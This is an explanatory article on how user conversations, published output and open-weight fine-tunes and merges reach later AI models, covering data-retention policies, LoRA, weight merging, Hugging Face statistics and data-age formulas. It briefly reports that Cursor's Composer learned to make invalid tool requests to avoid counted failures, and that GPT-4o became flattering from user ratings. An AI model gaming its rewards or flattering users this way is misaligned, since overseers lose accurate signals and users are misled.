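| Consumer sessions, training allowed | Yes | Up to 5 years |
| Consumer sessions, training refused | No | 30 days |
| API traffic | Not by default | 30 days, with exceptions |
| Feedback and bug reports, from consumers or businesses | Possible | 5 years |
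| Consumer sessions flagged for breaking the usage policy | For the safety team's models | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even when the user has allowed training on everything else. It may use flagged sessions to train the models that detect misuse, whatever the user chose.

If users turn off the setting that allows training on their chats and sessions, both old and new sessions are kept out of later training runs, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, but runs already in progress and finished models still include the data. Deleting a single chat also keeps it out of future training. A later model built on a new base could therefore lack a lesson that an earlier model learned from a withdrawn or deleted session, unless the developer passes it on in some other form.

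### From a session to a training example

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train its models on the entire conversation, the user's style preferences and data from Claude's browser extension. It excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the conversation.

This exclusion matters most for agents. If Claude reads a contract through a connector and summarizes it incorrectly, the record may contain the summary and the user's complaint but not the contract. Without the contract, nobody can repeat the task or check which clause Claude misread.

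Anthropic unlinks each session from the user's ID before using the session, and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* It also removes duplicates and classifies the data, according to its model reports. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many sessions remain after these steps.

It also doesn't describe how it turns a session into training material, but standard post-training methods suggest several possibilities. Suppose a user asks Claude to fix a program that shows the wrong dates. Claude's first fix fails a test, the user points out that it ignored time zones, and the second fix passes.

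For supervised fine-tuning, the developer could use the second repair as a good answer to the original request. It could also pair the two repairs and train a reward model to prefer the second. For reinforcement learning, it could restore the program to its original state and have a new model attempt the repair many times, using the test to score each attempt.

Reinforcement learning needs the most material because it requires a working copy of the whole project, and the session may contain only the files that Claude opened. The developer may find it easier to write a similar task from scratch. The developer then only needs to learn from the session that Claude tends to forget time zones, and the session's text never has to enter the training data.

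### Feedback and bug reports

When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. In 2024 the limit was ten years. Anthropic removes the link to the user before using the feedback, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations.

Feedback is also the main way business conversations enter training. According to the business version of the same help page, Anthropic doesn't train on its commercial customers' inputs and outputs by default, but it may train on a conversation that an employee reports or rates. One click can therefore make a long work session available for training. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn off the feedback buttons for everyone in the organisation.

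A user's rating helps the developer find conversations worth examining, but it contains little information. A thumbs-down on a 2,000-line program doesn't identify the faulty line, and a thumbs-up can mean that the program worked or only that the answer sounded good. OpenAI's use of such ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

### OpenAI's rules and the age of its data

OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. In its training summary for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a similar rule for Codex and says it filters the data to reduce personal information. The main difference for consumers is that Anthropic made its existing users answer a question about training before they could continue.

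The European form for these summaries has one question about data from interactions with the model itself and another about data from the provider's other products. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic answered yes to both for Claude Opus 5. The companies may have interpreted the first question differently, since a model has no public users before its release.

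Anthropic's employees do use models before release, though, and the company says it may train on data from their use of internal versions. This could be the fastest route, because if an employee corrects an unfinished checkpoint, the correction could help train the released version of that same model. But employees of an AI company are unlikely to run into the same problems as accountants or nurses.

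Based on the latest-data dates in OpenAI's summaries, any user data used for GPT-5.2 was at least 102 days old at launch. The minimum was 54 days for GPT-5.5 and 28 days for GPT-6 Astra. The newest conversations may have been much older.

Opus 5 has some data from its month of release, so the minimum delay could be close to zero. The summary has little detail that would narrow this down. The AI Accountability Lab criticised Anthropic for not listing the services that supplied the user data, and gave that part of the summary 45 out of 100 for transparency.

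### Output that people publish

A lesson from a conversation can also reach a later model through the web. A programmer might publish the repaired program, or explain in a blog post why Claude's first attempt failed. The programmer's privacy setting in Claude doesn't control whether an AI developer collects that page. The website's owner decides whether to block the developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages. Anthropic says its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows site owners' blocking instructions "where appropriate" and respects paywalls and password protection.

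Business work can reach a later model if it is published, despite the rule that excludes business traffic. If a company uses Claude through the API to write software and then releases the software publicly, Anthropic can collect the code like any other public code. Opus 5's training data includes datasets from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from Hugging Face. Failed attempts are usually lost, because people tend to publish the version that worked.

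A private session reaches only the company that runs the model, while published text, including any mistakes in it, can reach every developer. For example, several companies' models may have picked up a wrong knowledge cutoff from published ChatGPT transcripts.

This route is slow because the page has to appear before the model's cutoff, and the model is released only some time after that. A post published shortly before the cutoff may also have little effect on the model, as with news from the same period.

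Developers can train a new model directly on an older model's output, without waiting for that output to be collected from the web. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to generate synthetic training data for GPT-5.5, which was released 49 days after GPT-5.4. OpenAI says GPT-5.5's latest data is from February 2026. If that date covers synthetic data, GPT-5.4 was generating training data for GPT-5.5 before its own release in March. Such data can pass on the older model's knowledge, but it includes customer content only if the developer builds it from customer sessions.

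### A coding session on 15 October 2025

Suppose a programmer on the Pro plan used Claude Code on 15 October 2025 and had allowed training. The model was probably Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic recommended for most uses at the time. Haiku 4.5 came out that same day, too early to learn from the session. These are the later releases that matter most:

| Release | Days after the session | User data in Anthropic's model report | Training data cutoff after 15 October? |
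|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 40 | Yes, from users who opted in | No |
| Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 113 | Yes, from users who opted in | No |
| Sonnet 4.6 (17 February 2026) | 125 | Yes, from users who opted in | Anthropic's pages disagree |
| Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026) | 183 | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Opus 5 (24 July 2026) | 282 | Yes | Yes |

Opus 4.5 is the first release that could have used the session in post-training, but it probably didn't. If Anthropic fixed the weights on 1 November, as the snapshot's name suggests, it had only 17 days to collect the session, filter it, turn it into an example and train on it.

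Opus 4.6 is more plausible. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT's first months in GPT-4, which came out 104 days after ChatGPT, and Opus 4.6 had a similar 113 days.

The session could still be in the training data for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 despite their August 2025 cutoff, because Anthropic's model reports give no end date for user data. The cutoff would apply to a blog post the programmer wrote about the session that day. Opus 4.7 is the first model whose cutoff is after 15 October on all of Anthropic's pages, so the delay for the post would be 183 days. It would be 125 days if Sonnet 4.6's data really ran to January 2026. At OpenAI, the first model in the GPT-5 series with a late enough cutoff was GPT-5.5, after 190 days.

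The model reports are weak evidence that a model learned from recent user sessions. Anthropic already listed data from opted-in users for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, before it changed its terms, so the same listing in a later report doesn't show that the data is recent. The reports for the models from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Sonnet 5 in June don't mention user data, but the Opus 5 report does.

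Anthropic seems more likely to have changed the wording of its reports than to have left user data out of those models. The shorter reports also stopped mentioning paid contractors, and Anthropic is unlikely to have stopped using their work. If it did leave user data out, a session that missed the February releases could not have reached a model until Opus 5, 282 days after the session took place.

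These dates are the earliest possible for one session. Anthropic can keep the session in its training pipelines until about October 2030 and could use it in any model it trains before then, or in none.

### Which lessons are likely to be lost

Private business work is probably the largest loss of potential training data. Companies use Claude on their own code, contracts and customer records, and by default none of this trains a later model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal requirements and enforcing the usage policy. A customer that decides six months later to share its old sessions would usually have to supply them from its own records.

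Developers can replace some of this experience by working with experienced professionals to create examples, as OpenAI did with office work for GPT-5.5. An accountant can write a realistic exercise about a tax return, but is less likely to think of the unusual combination of software and paperwork that made an agent fail at a real firm.

Rare corrections are also easy to lose. In an invented example, 1,000 coding sessions run into the same fault in a little-used software library. If 600 are on business accounts or the API, 400 remain. Half of those users allow training, which leaves 200, and one in five of them explains what went wrong. That leaves 40 useful sessions. If the developer trains on a random 1% of the sessions it is allowed to use, the chance that it picks none of the 40 is

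0.99^40 ≈ 0.67.

The correction would be missing from the sample two times out of three. If the fault were a thousand times as common, the same sample would contain about 400 corrections.

A developer could do better by searching for sessions in which users correct the model. But users are sometimes wrong, and claims about little-known libraries are hard to check. Keeping only corrections confirmed by several users would remove most of the false ones, but also true ones that only one person noticed.

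Other lessons are lost because the conversation contains no clear sign of success. A program can be checked with tests, but it may take a year to find out whether a business plan worked. Users often leave without saying whether the advice helped, and someone who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

Users may also report a failure outside the session where it originated. Suppose a repair looks fine at first but breaks three weeks later. If the user reopens the original session to complain, Anthropic has the repair and the complaint together. If the user starts a new chat, the two are in separate records without the user's ID, and the original session still looks like a success.

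## Open-weight models: fine-tunes and merges within days

A conversation with Claude trains a later Claude only if and when Anthropic chooses to use it. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a few suitable chips can train the model further and publish the result. Outsiders have often done this within days or weeks, long before the developer released a successor. Most of these derivatives have very few users, however, and the new training in one rarely carries over to the others.

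### From LLaMA to Vicuna in five weeks

Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models, on 24 February 2023. Willison wrote in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that LLaMA's biggest weakness was that it had not been trained to follow instructions. A Stanford team had just fixed this in the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion parameters.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started from 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 examples in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by the five students on the team, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The test covered only single requests, such as writing an email, so it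 doesn't show that the two models were equally capable.

Vicuna followed on 30 March. A group from several universities made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT (LMSYS, *Vicuna*, 2023).

| Model | Release | Days after LLaMA | Training data | GPU-hours | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 24 February 2023 | – | 1 trillion tokens | 82,000 | – |
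| LLaMA 13B | 24 February 2023 | – | 1 trillion tokens | 135,000 | – |
| Alpaca 7B | 13 March 2023 | 17 | 52,000 examples | 24 | under $600, including data |
| Vicuna 13B | 30 March 2023 | 34 | 70,000 conversations | about 190 | about $300 |

Pretraining the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA took about 700 times as many GPU-hours as turning it into Vicuna. GPT-4 graded Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation non-scientific and found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code.

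The ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna were at most four months old, because ChatGPT had been public for only that long. They reached another developer's model because users had published them. Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July, nearly five months after LLaMA.

DeepSeek-R1 had a similar effect in January 2025, on a larger scale. DeepSeek released it with six smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1, so R1's way of reasoning reached two other model families the same day. By the end of the month, according to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, developers had published more than 500 derivatives, with 2.5 million downloads in total. DeepSeek did not update R1 itself until 28 May.

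### Low-rank fine-tuning

Alpaca and Vicuna came from full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights.

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning replaces a matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a table of changes as large as W. LoRA instead builds the changes from two thin matrices:

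ΔW = B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning has to learn 16.8 million changes. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

The saving comes from restricting which changes are possible. Suppose the rank is 1, B is a column containing 1 and 2, and A is a row containing 3 and −1. Their product has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). At this rank, every row of the product is a multiple of the same row, whatever values training produces. A higher rank allows more varied changes but requires more numbers.

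LoRA needs less memory because it adjusts fewer numbers, and training software stores extra information for each number it adjusts. It also produces a small file, called an adapter, which people can share separately and add to their copy of the base model.

LoRA's restriction can even be useful. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese. Full fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on general Japanese tests by 12 to 19 points. With LoRA, one model's score rose by 0.3 points and the others fell by about 4, and all three did better on new mathematics problems than after full fine-tuning. With so little data, full fine-tuning probably overwrote skills the models already had.

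### Adding two derivatives together

Merging combines the weights of several derivatives into one model without further training. A common method is to work out how each derivative differs from their shared base and add the differences to that base:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, θᵢ for the weights of derivative i, and λᵢ for how strongly that derivative's changes count.

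Suppose a model had only two weights, and one developer had fine-tuned it on Japanese and another on mathematics. If both values of λ are 1, the merge looks like this:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Japanese model | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics model | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Merged model | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Only the Japanese model changed the first weight, so the merged model keeps that change in full. The Japanese model lowered the second weight by 0.3, and the mathematics model raised it by 0.4. These changes nearly cancel, so the merged weight stays close to the base and loses most of the mathematics model's change. This is called interference. Reducing λ for the Japanese model to 0.5 raises the second weight to 1.25, but it also lowers the first to 1.25.

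A method called TIES reduces interference by first ignoring small changes. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, it would set the second weight to 1.4, which preserves the mathematics change and drops the Japanese one. Another method, DARE, randomly deletes many of each model's changes so that fewer of them conflict, and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90% of the changes, it multiplies the others by ten.

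The formula works only if the weight in a given position has a similar role in every model. Models derived from the same base inherit its arrangement, but models trained separately can store similar skills in different places. If the models differ in size, their weight positions don't match.

### An evolved merge

Developers had mostly chosen the settings for a merge by trial and error. Akiba and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, automated the choice. To build a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, they started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models. All three were derived from Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral.

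They used DARE and TIES together, with two settings for each model: the weight of its changes and the share of them to keep. The search for the best six settings went as follows:

1. An evolutionary algorithm proposed several combinations of settings.
2. The system built a merged model from each combination.
3. Each merged model answered 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese.
4. The algorithm used the scores to propose better combinations.

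After 1,000 trials, the researchers tested the highest-scoring merge on 250 other problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese, % correct | General Japanese, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
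| TIES merge, standard settings | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE and TIES merge, standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| WizardMath after LoRA fine-tuning | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved merge | 52.0 | 70.5 |

The evolved merge solved some problems that all three original models had failed. It also did better on general Japanese than any of them, and slightly better than one Japanese model with ten times as many parameters. Its lead over GPT-3.5 (52.0% to 50.4%) was only four questions.

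The other merges show how much the settings matter. The standard TIES merge did worse on the target task than any of its parent models. Adding irrelevant models also made good settings harder to find. In this version of the experiment, the score was 50.0% with no irrelevant models and 40.8% with eight.

Merging needed no training, but it still took computation, since testing 1,000 merges on 1,069 problems meant generating more than a million answers. The Japanese model also depended on earlier training. Another developer had continued pretraining Mistral 7B on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, which Akiba and colleagues estimate took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The merge put that training to a new use without repeating it.

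Models can also be combined by stacking their layers, which doesn't require a shared base. With standard settings, the stacked model answered none of the problems correctly. An evolved version answered 36.4% correctly, well below the score of the model made by merging weights.

Merging also works on much larger models. *Assembly of Experts* describes how the German company TNG merged DeepSeek's R1 and V3-0324 in April 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released V3-0324. The merged model was about as good at reasoning as R1 but wrote roughly 40% fewer tokens. The two models probably share a base, which made the merge possible.

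### Two million models, most of them unused

Hugging Face hosts most published derivatives. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public models there on 28 February 2026. About 734,000 were less than six months old, an average of roughly 4,000 new models a day. The total covers all kinds of models, including image and speech models, and many are original models or compressed copies.

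*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study of how these models are related, used the labels that developers attach to their models to build family trees covering 1.86 million models. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains the original and 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from the original, 13 of them by quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own, but their descendants extended the tree to five generations.

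Some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep, but long chains are unusual. The study found 191,072 recorded fine-tuning links. By its counts of family structures, most of these fine-tunes started from an original model. About 21% came from another fine-tune, and about 6% had at least three earlier generations behind them. Merges were much rarer than other derivatives. The true numbers are higher, since the study could count only relationships that developers had recorded.

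Developers also change which bases they use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 leading open language models, excluding those with five or fewer downloads. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Llama kept that 11% even though Meta had released few open models in the previous year. Some developers were still training old bases further, as DeepSeek did with V3.

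Most of these models attract little interest. Wu and colleagues looked at 967,002 models that were at least six months old and large enough to contain real weights. Only 66,909 of them, or 7%, had two or more likes. Likes are an imperfect measure, since people often use a model without liking it, but downloads show a similar pattern. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, found that over 90% of models had 15 or fewer downloads a month. They also report that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads. That figure looks doubtful, since it would be only about 30 of the two million models then on the site.

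Derivatives as a group are still popular. The study *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models with continued pretraining and 4% to quantized models. However, a company's official chat model can count as a derivative of its own base model, so these figures don't measure how much people use models made by outsiders.

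Most derivatives could get little use because they are bad. Kahana and colleagues tested this on more than 2,000 models from four families, using questions on science, common sense, mathematics and programming. A randomly chosen model from the Llama 3.1 8B family answered 60% correctly, compared with 71% for the best official version, so most users were right to ignore most derivatives.

Some less popular derivatives performed much better than the popular ones. The best derivative in the Llama family scored 96.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the best of the popular versions. In the Mistral 7B family, the scores were 80.7% and 40.6%. These gains are too large to be luck, though some derivatives may have trained on very similar problems. Gains of about one point elsewhere in the study are less convincing, because the researchers picked the best of hundreds of models.

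More than 90% of these overlooked models had no documentation of the skill they were good at. Kahana and colleagues developed a faster way to find them, which gives every model the same few questions and quickly discards the worst models. With an average of 50 questions per model, it usually found one of the top three or four models in a family. Testing every model on all 2,500 questions would have taken 50 times as many answers.

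### Coding products with open bases

The most widely used derivatives may be inside commercial products. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2 (released in March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (released on 18 May) on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Moonshot had paid for the pretraining, so Cursor could concentrate on reinforcement learning with harder programming tasks and on Composer's communication style.

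According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a review of Composer 2.5, the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. Anthropic and OpenAI had released those models about a month earlier. In October 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, similarly built its SWE-1.5 model by training an open-weight base that it didn't name.

Cursor could also use data from its users to release a new Composer checkpoint "as often as every five hours", Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before releasing it. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

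Five hours is close to a lower limit for this kind of learning, because users have to react before the model can learn from them. At the time, they usually did so in less than an hour. Feedback on an agent that works alone all day would arrive much later. This kind of learning also depends on correct rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, and Composer learned to make such requests when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

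### Whether derivatives form one learning population

Thousands of people improving models at once could in principle learn much faster than a single company, but only if each improvement spreads. Sharing model weights is a poor way to spread them.

One obstacle is that most pairs of derivatives can't be merged. Qwen accounts for 69% of new derivatives, but its models come in many sizes and several generations. An improvement to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model can't simply be added to a smaller Qwen3 model, an older Qwen2.5 model or any Llama model. When Alibaba trains a new base model from scratch, the weight changes that outsiders made to the old one don't carry over either.

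Merging models adds no new training data. Sakana AI's model could solve new problems because its parent models already had the necessary language and math skills. But if a software library changed last month and none of the parent models was trained on the new version, no choice of λ will add that information to the merged model. Someone has to collect examples of the new version and train a model on them.

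The original developer doesn't automatically benefit from fine-tunes and merges of its model. Moonshot, for example, can't learn from Cursor's user sessions unless Cursor shares them or publishes something based on them. Akiba and colleagues compare the way enthusiasts build on one another's models to open-source software development. In open-source software, though, a contributor can propose a change of a few lines, which the maintainers can read, test and add to the main version. A fine-tune may change billions of weights at once, and nobody can tell by reading them which ones contain the useful part.

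Methods and data can also spread between models that don't share a base. LMSYS built Vicuna with an improved version of Alpaca's training scripts, 17 days after Stanford released Alpaca. DeepSeek used its training examples for R1 to improve Qwen and Llama models, which it couldn't have done by merging weights. Sakana AI (2024) published its evolutionary method, which was later added to mergekit, a popular merging tool, so others could use it on their own models. A developer can also add a good public dataset to the training data for its next base model, and every derivative of that base then inherits what the model learned from it.

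This reply is strongest where developers publish more than weights. Stanford released Alpaca's data, but LMSYS kept Vicuna's conversations private. The training data for WizardMath and Abel isn't public either, so Sakana AI could merge the two models but couldn't retrain a newer base on the same material. Laufer and colleagues also found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have text marked as automatically generated. If a developer publishes neither the data nor a description, other people can copy the derivative but will have trouble teaching a different model anything useful it learned.

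Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* proposes to make merging more systematic by evolving a group of specialised models that compete and combine their skills. Software would choose which models to combine, whereas on Hugging Face someone first has to notice that a good derivative exists.

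## How the cases compare in delay, volume and spread

Vicuna came out 34 days after LLaMA, and GPT-4 Turbo came out nearly eight months after GPT-4. Those intervals don't show how old the data in each model was, how much its developer had learned from users, or how many people used it. This section compares the main cases on a single scale of delay, then by volume and spread.

### The average age of the newest data

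Let L be a model's release lag, and let T be the time from its release to the next cutoff-advancing release. On launch day, the model's newest data is L days old. It gets one day older every day, so it is L + T days old when a model with newer data comes out. Because the age rises steadily, its average is halfway between the two:

average age = (L + (L + T)) / 2 = L + T/2

The table applies this to four pairs of models, in days.

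| Model and successor | Age at release (L) | Time to newer data (T) | Age when replaced | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 530 | 237 | 767 | 649 |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4 | about 180 | 484 | about 660 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 143 | 133 | 276 | 210 |
| Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 | 54 | 39 | 93 | 74 |

The averages are about 21 months for GPT-4 (22 if its data ended at the start of September 2021 rather than the end), 14 for DeepSeek V3, 7 for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 for Opus 5.

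Every row but the first depends on an assumption. DeepSeek states no cutoff, so its row uses the drop in July 2024 that outside tests found, and assumes that no release before V4 had newer data. The GPT-5.5 row assumes that GPT-5.6, released on 9 July 2026, did not have a later cutoff than GPT-5.5. If it did, T was only 77 days and the average was about 182 days, or six months.

The Opus 5 row crosses product lines, because Fable is a more expensive tier. A customer staying with Opus had to wait until Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, which made T 60 days and the average age 84 days. Anthropic gives cutoffs only by month, so either figure could be up to a month too low.

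### How long an event waits

If a developer keeps to a regular schedule, L + T/2 is also the average time from an event to the release of the first model that includes it. As with OpenAI's models, this average is the later model's lag plus half the time between the cutoffs before and after the event. Here the lag is always L, and the cutoffs, like the releases, are T apart. With a four-month lag and cutoffs four months apart, both averages are six months.

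Over a long period, the average age of the newest data in any released model equals the average time a day's events take to reach one, even on an irregular schedule. If the newest data is 200 days old today, then 200 days of events have yet to reach a released model. Adding up this number for every date over several years counts each day's events once for every day they wait, so the ages and the waits have the same total.

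The age of a model's newest data and the time events take to reach a model can differ widely for a single pair of models. GPT-4's newest data was 21 months old on average, but events between its cutoff and GPT-4 Turbo's took only about 16 months to reach a model. That time depends on the lag of the model that first includes the event, and Turbo's lag was about a third of GPT-4's.

### Why the interval between version names gives the wrong answer

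Using the time between consecutive releases as T can understate the age of a model's data, because some releases don't update its general knowledge. DeepSeek made eight releases after V3, up to and including V4, about 60 days apart on average. With T = 60, the average age of V3's data would be about 210 days, or seven months. The true figure is probably twice that, because most of those releases did not update the model's general knowledge.

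A refresh does count as an update for other kinds of data, such as user feedback. In the hypothetical timeline in the first section, version 1.0 came out six months after its cutoff, and the next model with a later cutoff came out eight months later, so the general knowledge in version 1.0 was ten months old on average. Its newest user feedback was only one month old at release, and a refresh with newer feedback came out every two months, so the newest feedback was two months old on average.

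The formula works for both user data and general knowledge as long as each has its own L and T. The lag for user data in real models is unknown, so we can only calculate a best case. The latest data of any kind in GPT-5.5 was at least 54 days old at launch, and GPT-5.6 followed after 77 days. If both models had learned from the most recent conversations possible, the average age of the user data would have been about 93 days, less than half the average for general knowledge.

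### Adoption lag

These averages assume that everyone switches to the new model on launch day. If a customer always switches A days later, the data in use is A days older throughout:

average age in use = L + T/2 + A

A month's delay adds 5% to GPT-4's average age and about 40% to Opus 5's. As developers shorten the other delays, slow adoption makes up more of the total.

A developer can nearly eliminate the adoption lag in a consumer product. OpenAI finished rolling out its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT the day after the rollout began. Programmers who use an alias also switch automatically, but others have to switch manually.

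The best evidence on how quickly programmers switch models comes from Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects applications to models from many developers. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* quotes the company's November 2026 report, which found that more than half of requests to language models through the gateway went to models less than two months old, up from under three in ten. Within a month of a model's peak, three-quarters of the teams that had used it had moved to another. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA ahora tienen una vida media de solo 6* (2026) adds that by September, almost 17% of users were on models less than two weeks old.

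Both articles also repeat Vercel's headline figure, a half-life of about six weeks, without defining it precisely. It can't mean that the number of teams using a model halves every six weeks after the peak, because about 61% would then remain after a month, not 25%. The half-life may instead be counted from the model's release, or measure traffic or spending. Whichever it is, it describes how quickly customers leave a model, which is only indirect evidence of how quickly they adopt its successor.

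An earlier report, Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, covers traffic up to April 2026 and measures adoption more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February and handled most of the Sonnet family's tokens in its first full month. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April and handled nearly a quarter of the Opus family's tokens that month. It was available for only half of April, so its share during that time was probably close to half. The older versions still worked, so customers had chosen to switch. Two to six weeks seems a reasonable estimate of the adoption lag for these customers.

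Other customers probably switch models more slowly. As Clubic points out, the gateway's users are not the whole market, and they chose a tool whose main attraction is easy switching. Many also use several models at once. In April, teams with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used 35 models on average, so a team that switches to a new model may be switching for only one of its tasks.

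The measured age of the models in use also depends on whether Vercel counts tokens or requests. In September, TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* reported that most tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models less than four months old. The two-month figure in November was for requests, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that adoption sped up.

Switching doesn't always bring newer data either. A team that moved from Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra in September went from a May cutoff to an April one. Teams can also get newer data without seeking it. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that nine out of ten teams using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and that more of them switched to Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 costs about half as much per token, and its cutoff is four months later.

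Some programs keep calling an old model until its developer turns it off. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) says GPT-5 leaves OpenAI's API on 11 December 2026, exactly a year after GPT-5.2 came out with newer data. A program that used GPT-5 until that day would be relying on data 802 days old. From 1 December, Google instead sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, so customers switch even if they don't change their code.

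### Volume and spread

A developer could update its models every week and still pass on very little experience if it had collected only a few useful sessions or if hardly anyone used the new version. A comparison therefore needs to include volume and spread as well as delay. Volume is the amount of usable experience the developer collects in each cycle, and spread is the share of running copies that receive the result. Developers don't publish how many copies they run, so the share of requests, tokens or spending has to serve as a proxy for spread.

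Volume depends partly on the length of the cycle:

volume = experience per day × days in the cycle × share available for training

Suppose users have 100 million conversations a day with a developer's models, and the developer can train on 10% of them. In a 133-day cycle, like the one from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the developer collects 1.33 billion usable conversations. In a 39-day cycle, like the one from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, it collects 390 million. The total over a year is the same, but the data arrives in smaller, more frequent batches with the shorter cycle.

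Growth in use can make up for a shorter cycle. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT went from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August. If usable conversations had doubled over the same seven months, each 133-day cycle would have yielded about one and a half times as many as the one before. But Epoch counts users, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many of their conversations it trains on.

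The kind of work matters too. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, so the large models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. These models usually get the harder and longer tasks, which could teach a later model more than simple questions do. However, developers may not be able to train on much of this work. Anthropic, for example, excludes business traffic from training by default.

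When businesses send more requests to large models, whatever those models have learned also spreads more widely, but the most capable model usually handles a minority of the traffic. TechCentral.ie reports that GPT-6 Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI models two days after Vercel added it to the gateway. From 4 to 16 September, however, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol together handled 27% of OpenAI's tokens there, while the much cheaper Luna and Nano models handled more than twice as many. An improvement made only in Astra would not have affected at least 73% of those tokens.

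Tunguz's *Model release exhaustion* reports that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter, a similar service, went to models below the state of the art. Some of those tokens may have come from models with new data, because cheap models can be recent too. Haiku 5.5, for example, has the same June 2026 cutoff as Fable 5.1. If a developer trains all its tiers on new data, that data can reach most of its traffic without the developer persuading anyone to pay for the top model.

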